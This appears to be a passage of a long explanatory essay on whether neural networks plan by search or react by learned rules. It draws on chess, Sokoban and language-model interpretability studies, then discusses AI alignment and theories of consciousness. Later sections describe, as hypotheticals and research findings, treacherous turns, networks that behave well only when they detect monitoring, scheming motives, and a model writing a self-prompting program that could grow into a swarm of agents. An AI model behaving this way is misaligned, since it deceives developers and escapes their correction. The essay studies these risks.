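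*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that Leela scores moves largely separately. The researchers broke a newer Leela network down into *features*, patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that influenced each move most. On average, 7.05 per cent of the features on either list were on both. The overlap was 1.63 per cent when one move was much more probable than the other and 8.39 per cent when the two were almost equally probable. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the rival move. Some of this separation comes from the design, because Leela's last stage calculates a move's score from the square a piece leaves and the square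 it reaches.

So Leela considers several moves at once, scores some of them partly by where they lead, and favours the one with the highest score. This comes close to the definition of run-time search. But Cruz also found that the components involved depend on the pattern of squares in the puzzle and on whether checkmate is near. For some patterns, he found that no single component mattered much. He says he can't tell whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

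His results suggest something between a general search and a list of memorised combinations. The link that Jenner and colleagues found responds in the same way to certain arrangements of three moves, whether they are moves one to three or three to five. A memorised combination would not be reusable like this, whereas a general search would work for every arrangement.

### Solutions that the network discards

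One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how unreliable the process can be. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the experimenters copied the feature for a rook's protection onto h7, as if Black's rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, so Leela's output does depend on whether Black can defend. But when they deleted the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. A program that tried every move and checked for mate would find the mate whether or not it registered the pawn on g2.

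Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common and follow a pattern. They worked out which move Leela would choose if the calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. They repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Cutting the single link in layer 12 still lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and probes could still identify the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. The look-ahead had apparently worked, but later processing changed the choice of move.

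In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved giving up material, and Leela usually replaced it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had a general preference for safety, which serves it well in most games. They tested this by shifting the activations in layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. After this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved.

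Leela's network also has a separate output that estimates who is winning. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly, so any comparison that takes place inside Leela must be a different one.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove the fault by training. They had a Leela network play against itself without search and adjusted it according to the results, with a penalty to keep it from abandoning moves it had originally rated highly. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9 per cent of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9, and 81 per cent of checkmates in four, up from 77. In 71 per cent of the original failures, the correct move had been the network's second choice. Training moved some of these into first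 place, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given less than about 5 per cent probability. The network became better at choosing among moves it already favoured, and there is no sign that it learned to look further ahead. Another version, trained only on puzzles, gained most in puzzle-solving but lost about 260 rating points in play, so the ability to calculate a combination is evidently only part of what makes these networks strong.

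None of these studies gave Leela a new goal. Cruz suggests testing networks on chess with slightly different rules, which would be a revaluation test. If Leela kept playing for checkmate in a variant where checkmating the opponent loses the game, that would show that its look-ahead serves a goal built into the weights, which nobody could replace as they can the goal of a search program.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

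The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving it a planner or a model of the game. The network passes its activations through the same three layers three times before each move and carries them over to the next move.

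After training, the experimenters made the network wait for a few steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, although nobody had trained it to use the extra time. A network with a more conventional memory did not improve when made to wait. The first network's play is cognitive by Ginsberg's criterion, which counts behaviour as cognitive if more mental effort can improve it, but the result doesn't show what happens during the wait.

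Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the same type of network. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. With these probes, they could read off whole routes before the player took them. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations on a few squares to favour the long route, which the network often took. They also found that plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking steps.

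In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. For each direction of movement, the network has a group of activations laid out like the board. A high value on a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The weights between these groups extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take its place.

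These weights contain part of a world model, because they represent how a push changes a box's position. The network uses them to build routes, drop those that fail and replace them, which fits the definition of run-time search much better than anything yet found in Leela. Taufeeque and others had also noticed in 2024 that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it has to commit to a route. Its goal is only partly replaceable. Each level can put the marked squares in new places, but the network would need more training to do something other than put boxes on them.

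### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can still plan ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The line it wrote ended with "rabbit".

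The experimenters then changed the model's features at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended with "green". The words before the ending changed as well, so the model had been using the planned final word to choose them. The planned word is, in a modest sense, a represented goal that an experimenter can replace. The two active rhymes also suggest that the model had more than one candidate, but the experiment doesn't show that it worked out a line for each and compared them.

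Other models may do the same task without such a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning only if it represents a later token in advance and this representation affects the tokens in between. By this standard, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised its rhymes. On simple programming tasks, it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.

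A model can also hold information about later words without having prepared for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that what helps predict the next word often happens to help with later ones. They tested this by training models with no credit for computation that was useful only for later words. On ordinary text, these models did nearly as well as normally trained ones, though the gap grew with model size. A probe that can predict future words is therefore weak evidence of planning. The experiments on Claude are stronger evidence because they altered the supposed plan and the text changed to match.

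### Simple parts and simple methods

Some researchers think of a network as a large collection of simple heuristics, each of which recognises a pattern and adds a little to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something like this in how language models do arithmetic, where one might most expect a proper method. Individual neurons responded to patterns in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range, and each raised the probability of the answers that fitted. The models they studied reached the right answer by combining many of these rough heuristics, rather than by adding and subtracting column by column.

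Whether this contradicts the evidence of planning depends on what the claim is. If the claim is that a network is made of simple parts, it is compatible with search. Each unit in the unrolled counter game does only a little arithmetic, yet together the units search the game. The Sokoban network's weights do nothing more complicated at each step than extend or shorten a path by a square. Enough simple functions can make up any computation, so in this form the heuristics view rules out very little.

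A stronger version holds that the parts never form a general method, and that a network does well only because it has a shortcut for nearly every situation it meets. The Sokoban results do conflict with this version, because the network uses the same few operations to build different plans for different levels. Leela is harder to classify. Its look-ahead reuses some components at different depths, but it works better for some patterns of moves than for others, and a preference for safe play can override it. Sandmann and colleagues place their results between the two views, since the network contains both a learned algorithm and heuristics that compete with it.

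Methods for inspecting networks may favour the view that they rely on shortcuts, because a neuron with a simple function is easier to find than a calculation spread over many layers. Testing a network on unusual combinations of familiar elements is more useful. A collection of shortcuts should fail when none of them fits, while a general method should keep working until it runs out of space or time.

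### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer runs once per token. A longer problem gives the network more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. This matters when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose someone lines up five different cups and swaps two at a time, many times over. The obvious way to find the final order is to follow the swaps one by one, but there may be far more swaps than layers.

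William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve. Most researchers believe such circuits can't solve the cups problem for every number of swaps, though nobody has proved it.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal let the transformer write down intermediate steps and read them back before it answers. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers. In the cups problem, the model can write the new order after every swap, so it only has to follow one swap at a time. They proved, under some assumptions about the design, that a transformer can do anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one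 reading of the problem, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the problem's length. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

These theorems concern problems of unlimited length, so they don't set a limit for chess on a 64-square board. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. A model that writes down many steps isn't necessarily searching, since it can follow a thousand swaps without evaluating any alternatives.

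Writing out steps makes search easier for a language model, because it can describe one option, judge it, describe another and return to the better one. If the model does this and its choice depends on what it wrote, it is searching at run time, even if no single forward pass compares options.

### Where the system ends

Whether a trained network is a cognitive engine can therefore depend on how much of the surrounding program one includes. The chess player that Ruoss and colleagues built is a simple example, because a short loop outside the network compares the moves. In another version, the network evaluates only positions, so the program also applies the rules of chess to find where each move leads. The surrounding code, not the network's weights, then provides both a one-move lookahead and a perfect model of the game.

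Ruoss and colleagues also measured how two other networks play inside different programs. The figures are ratings from a tournament among the programs:

| Network | Choosing directly from its proposed moves | Judging the position after each move | With 400 steps of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The trained system is the same within each row, and the program around it accounts for a difference of more than 500 points. Whether "Leela" searches depends on which column is meant. In the last column it certainly does, whatever happens inside the network.

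At least three things could count as the system when we ask whether a language model searches. The first is the weights, which do nothing until a program runs them. The second is the generation loop, which feeds each new token back in and can carry out a search in writing. The third is the model with tools, which can also save notes, run programs and act on the results, so some of the comparing may happen in software that nobody trained. If a language model passes a chess position to Stockfish and repeats the answer, the combined system searches, but it would be a mistake to attribute that search to the weights.

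In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that show how much the program around a model can affect its score. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the program that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

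The 37-point difference shows that Astra's performance depends on parts outside its weights, but not that either combination searches. Better access to earlier observations would help both a system that compares plans and one that reacts to what it has already seen, as Akam's simple learner did once its description of the situation included the last trial. To tell which is happening, an experimenter would have to find the candidate actions in the activations, the written steps or the harness, and check whether changing one action's value changes what the system does.

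## What a sharp line would be used for

Some people want a line between reacting and working things out because it might help them change what a network pursues. An engineer who found the candidate actions inside the network, and the standard it used to choose among them, might be able to change that standard. Others want a line to predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations, to judge which systems could betray their makers, or to decide which systems are conscious.

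### Finding a goal and replacing it

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Wentworth suggests a direct way to do this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), and calls it "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a capable system will develop a general-purpose search and a concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends. Researchers would locate both and rewire the search to make the concept its goal, much as a programmer can reverse the goal of the search in the counter game by changing one line.

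Retargeting would solve the "inner alignment" problem, which is that a system trained towards one goal may end up with another. It wouldn't settle which goal to choose, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thinks researchers would probably have to specify the target in the system's own concepts, and repeat the rewiring during training while the search was still forming. His plan for alignment in *The Plan* (2025) still ends with retargeting.

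In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a search. A system that can carry out 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans, and a new standard for choosing among them might change little.

Shah also pointed out that the search might be only a subroutine that a larger system calls when it has a problem to solve, much as a driver uses a route planner. The subroutine would get a new goal with each call, and the part that mattered for safety would be the one that chose those goals. Locking the route planner to one destination would make it less useful without changing where the driver wanted to go.

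Wentworth replied that a good search calls itself to solve parts of a problem, and that researchers should retarget only the "outermost call". The inner calls could still receive whatever goals the outer one set. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he still expected search to play a minor role in real systems. The proposal therefore needs a search at the top of the system, with the other parts serving its goal.

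The two also disagreed about people. Wentworth thought that someone with the right tools could retarget an adult human's search, since we already give people new goals all the time. For example, a colleague of his once had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and another time had to get books shipped abroad by Christmas. But Wentworth also said that most people mostly act on stored responses, and that a person whose search had one permanent target would behave quite unlike a normal human.

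Another commenter objected that stored knowledge is often useful only for the old goal. If Stockfish's goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, its estimates of who is winning and its endgame tables would no longer help. A search of the counter game has the same problem if it relies on an outdated list of won and lost piles.

Some stored knowledge does carry over. In Wentworth's example, a planner estimates distances in a maze by ignoring the walls, which works for any destination. How well a retargeted system pursues its new goal would therefore depend on how much of its knowledge is about the world rather than the old goal. The commenter expected the loss to be large enough that specialised systems would outcompete retargeted ones. A respondent thought competition might be mild enough that an inefficient system with the right goal would suffice.

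*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt at retargeting a small agent in a simple open-ended environment. Probes found no more information about goals in the agent's activations than in its current observations, so there was apparently no explicit goal to replace. The experimenter could still change the agent's aims by training copies of it on other objectives, then transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's five million weights into the original. The original then did as well as the copy on the new objective.

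The study concludes that the agent had partly retargetable reflexes and no retargetable long-term reasoning. Changing at most 1 per cent of the weights is a small intervention, but somebody first had to train a copy to learn which weights to change. Wentworth hopes to avoid that training by pointing an existing search at an existing concept. The study tested only one toy agent, so it doesn't show what larger systems contain.

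A goal may also be in several places at once. *Editing the Goal* (2026) describes a way to check this in a network that controls a robot. The experimenters leave the written instruction unchanged and replace the network's activations, first at the word that names the goal, then across the whole instruction, and finally for the camera images as well.

Inferring a goal from behaviour wouldn't help with any of this. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. An engineer can't work out which part to rewire from a good fit.

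A replaceable goal doesn't have to belong to a search either. The formula with *g* in the counter game accepts either of two goals without comparing anything. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a more realistic case, the *decision transformer*. This network learns from records of games, then predicts what a player would do given that the player eventually wins. The desired result is an input, but the network doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to bring it about, because it never computes which action that is.

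Retargeting therefore needs a part that holds the goal and controls most of what the system does. Holding the goal is a fairly sharp condition and the amount of control is a matter of degree, but neither is the same as comparing options.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge uses his distinction to predict how far a system's behaviour can depart from what it has done before. Given enough computation, he argues, a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far, because it follows its objective wherever the search leads. An amortised optimiser extends the patterns in its training data, so its behaviour should stay near them. Developers could influence an amortised optimiser through their choice of data as well as its objective, whereas they would have to get a direct optimiser's objective exactly right.

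Extra computation should also affect the two differently. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The internet of 2022 contains no such book, but it does contain speculation about what one might include. A model that fits this text more closely will only get better at imitating the speculation. He concludes that if the data make unsafe behaviour unlikely, more computation should make an amortised system safer. The main remaining risk, in his view, is *misgeneralisation*, in which the system extends the patterns wrongly.

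Several commenters thought this too reassuring. One argued that almost anything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, and that relying on good data only replaces the original problem with that of getting the data. A network could imitate a dataset showing exactly how a superintelligence should solve alignment, but nobody has one. Another accepted that errors on familiar data shrink predictably as networks grow, but doubted that anyone could infer from this how large the errors will be in unfamiliar situations, which nobody can list in advance.

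Matthew Barnett had already argued in *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (2020) that a purely reactive system could fail badly in such situations. He imagines a lunar lander that learns to land on a pad between two flags. The pad is always red in training, so the lander learns rules for steering towards red ground, firing its thrusters one way if red is to the left and another way if it is to the right. On a later mission the pad is blue and a crater is red, so the lander steers skilfully into the crater.

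The example is imaginary, but it shows that "staying near the training data" can refer to a system's actions or to their outcomes. The lander still flies to the red patch, and each burst of its thrusters might resemble thousands in training, but the outcome is new. Millidge's prediction may hold for a system's actions and still fail for their outcomes, which are what its owners care about.

Millidge also admitted that an amortised optimiser might contain a direct one, if the best way to fit the data is to solve each problem as it comes. He thought this would be difficult within a single pass through a network with no loops, but he was unsure. A commenter doubted that anyone knows what such networks can't contain. Millidge thought it more feasible when a model can carry information from one pass to the next, for example through a scratchpad. Language models that write out their reasoning do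 this routinely. So knowing that developers trained a system by amortised optimisation doesn't settle which of Millidge's two predictions applies to it.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction affects behaviour. Developers with a model that scores answers can have a language model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can train the language model to write high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. If the scores are imperfect, optimising for them too hard eventually makes the answers worse. A commenter on Millidge's essay reported research in which this deterioration followed a different mathematical form for each method. However, the research used familiar kinds of input, and the commenter wanted to see the same comparison for unfamiliar ones, because Millidge's prediction is about those.

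None of this requires a sharp line between policies and cognitive processes. Millidge himself expects advanced AI to be a mixture that is mostly amortised, as he thinks people are, so his prediction for a real system would depend on the proportions. A forecaster would need to know how much the system computes afresh in each situation and which features its stored responses rely on. Barnett's lander is dangerous because of what its rules respond to, and a forecaster could not have inferred this from the fact that it contains no search.

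### Betrayal and dangerous plans

Deliberate deception would be a worse failure than landing in a crater. In a *treacherous turn*, a system behaves well while its developers can still correct it, and turns against them once they can't. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski says that systems which plan explicitly are more likely to raise this concern. He thinks a system that steers without searching might still be severely misaligned, but would not be planning to betray its developers. He adds that nobody yet understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

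A planned betrayal requires planning, almost by definition, but a betrayal can also follow a rule. Some orchids, without any planning, deceive male wasps into trying to mate with their flowers. Similarly, training could in principle produce a network that behaves well whenever it detects signs of monitoring and badly otherwise. Such a network could do great damage, though only in the kinds of situation its rule happens to fit.

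Search lets a system find ways to betray its developers that nothing in its training prepared, and this ability comes in degrees. A system that could predict how its developers would react to its next message, but not what they would do next month, might tell a convenient lie and still be unable to wait for a better opportunity. A planner would also be harder to stop than a system of fixed rules, because it can replace rules that become less likely to work as the situation moves further from training. A vague boundary between policies and cognitive processes wouldn't make any of this less dangerous.

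*Agents are dangerous*, a wiki page on agent foundations, gives a related reason to worry about search. A general-purpose search can optimise anything its world model covers. The page says the implications are very unclear for systems that have this structure only approximately. Developers would most need to understand this case, since most known systems are mixtures.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) puts the danger somewhere else. It tells a story about a language model with no memory and no wants, which can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of thought at a time. Its owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

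In the story the owner doesn't run the program. If someone did, Veedrac says, it might crash, submit a large number of orders, or grow into a swarm of programs that improve one another in pursuit of paperclips. The model had learned to give good answers, and a program that generates ideas and tries them is a good answer. It wrote the program for that reason, not because it wanted to become an agent. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling a different model.

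The last outcome is speculative, and the essay doesn't show that a model trained to predict text would give answers so much better than the text it learned from. But the central point doesn't depend on that outcome, because a plan that someone carries out has the same effects whatever produced it. In the counter game, the table beats the opponent as reliably as the search does.

One critic, in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, said it was clearly false, on any reasonable definition of the two, that agency is independent of optimisation power. The story does give agents an important role. The program is harmless text until somebody runs it, and Veedrac agrees that without an agent it is easier to hold back. Once running, the program generates options and tries them, so the model and the program together perform a search. A developer who inspected only the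 model's weights might find no search in them and wrongly conclude that the model was safe to connect to anything.

### Doing without the line

If a competent system can be dangerous whether or not it searches, researchers could talk about competence instead of search. Ngo suggested this in a discussion with Demski in 2020. Demski had proposed the name "mesa-controller" for a trained system that steers the world without necessarily searching, and Ngo preferred "competent policy". Such a policy may search, learn while in use, do both, or perhaps do neither. Ngo also wondered where the older term stops applying. If training updates a system every minute, or every hour, it isn't obvious whether the system or the training is doing the optimising.

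Demski replied that a system that answers each question without regard to what happens afterwards may be very capable, and even misaligned, but isn't steering the world. He wanted a term for competent systems whose actions serve some later result. That condition concerns how far ahead a system takes the effects of its choices into account, and either a search or a set of learned rules could meet it.

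In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes that a goal is more like a model of how the world should be than like the usual *utility function*. A utility function gives every possible state of the world a score, and a search can use the scores to rank its options. An architect may keep working towards a detailed idea of a great cathedral without being able to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another, or what gamble between them would be fair.

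Ngo thinks that agents near their goal mostly use control and agents far from it mostly use selection. A chief executive keeps a company on course by constantly correcting it, while a school student who hopes to become one has to choose among several plans. He also suggests that people choose their plans partly to maintain an idea of who they are, so the outermost process would again be control. A commenter objected that the student is still using control, since a person can live only one career. On that view, selection would be more like learning six dances, performing them all and letting a coach pick the best.

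Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and it yields no definite predictions. But if it is right, one agent uses both methods at different levels, so a label for the whole agent would be misleading. Retargeting would also be harder, because an engineer would have to replace a detailed model of the desired world and perhaps the self-image behind it.

In *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, model AI motivations without addressing mechanism. They treat a system's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations in the system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when training reinforces it because of the behaviour it causes. It could be a search for reward, a long-term scheme that requires good behaviour for now, or a collection of smaller motives that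 together happen to produce the right behaviour.

All three could do equally well in training, so selection on behaviour can't favour one over another. A forecaster needs another reason to expect one more than the others, such as the simplicity of the motive or evidence from inside the network. A forecaster can therefore use the model to explain which behaviour training will favour without drawing a line between searching and reacting. But mechanisms matter for predicting what the system will do after training, when a schemer and a collection of small motives may behave differently.

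### Loops and consciousness

In the arguments about safety, a difference between two procedures matters because it may eventually lead them to behave differently. One theory of consciousness draws a line even between systems that would always behave the same way. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole. The theory measures this with Φ (phi), roughly how much of its power over itself the system loses when it is divided in the least damaging way.

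A *recurrent* network has connections that form loops, so its parts can affect one another in both directions. In a *feedforward* network, signals travel only forward, so the later part never affects the earlier part. Separating the two in that direction loses nothing, so Φ is zero. According to the theory, a feedforward network has no experience, even if it behaves exactly like a recurrent network that has experience.

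This line is sharp, because Φ is either zero or more than zero, but it doesn't separate planners from reactive systems. The unrolled circuit for the counter game has a Φ of zero, while a single unit that made the same comparisons by feeding its results back to itself might have a positive Φ. Two simple switches that keep each other on don't compare anything, but they form a loop, and the theory's supporters accept that such simple systems can be conscious to a tiny degree.

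Adrien Doerig and colleagues attacked theories of this kind in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). Their argument also applies to recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do.
2. For any recurrent network, some feedforward network has the same inputs and outputs.
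3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. Measuring their internal activity can't settle which is conscious, because the theory is supposed to explain which activity goes with consciousness.

The theory implies that the feedforward network isn't conscious, so anyone who accepts the network's reports that it is conscious has to conclude that the theory is false. Dismissing the reports protects the theory, but then no experiment could count against it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science.

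Marius Usher (2021), in *Refuting the Unfolding-Argument*, denies that the two networks are equivalent. In his view, they match only in fixed relations between input and output, not in how their activity develops over time or how they respond to damage or alteration. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unfolding changes nothing, but it is less effective against the fourth premise, because we can't tell which network has experiences from the fact that they break down differently.

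Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun (2020) object in *A Reply to "The Unfolding Argument"* that the argument assumes a form of behaviourism. Researchers can also draw on their own experience, and integrated information theory starts from what experience is like. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that first-person experience can't rescue the theory. If a person's brain were unfolded, the person would go on describing a rich inner life, but according to the theory, that inner life would have vanished.

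In *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel show that the problem affects other theories too. A test compares the experience a theory predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience researchers infer from the system's reports. If the workings can change while the reports stay the same, the prediction and the inference will differ in some cases, and nearly any informative theory fails. If the two can never differ, as when a theory defines consciousness by behaviour, no test can refute the theory. The unfolding argument may therefore reveal a general weakness in how scientists test such theories, which would make it a poor reason to reject this one.

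Block's talking table raises the same issue, but Block didn't offer his view as a theory for experiments to confirm. An engineer can open a machine and see whether it compares options, because comparing is something the machine does. The engineer can also see whether its signals loop, but the dispute is about whether loops matter for consciousness.

Integrated information theory draws its line between physical systems rather than procedures, so its supporters apply Φ to the chips in a computer and not to the program the chips are running. Unrolling a loop in software might leave the hardware's Φ almost unchanged, while implementing the same program in different hardware could change it completely.
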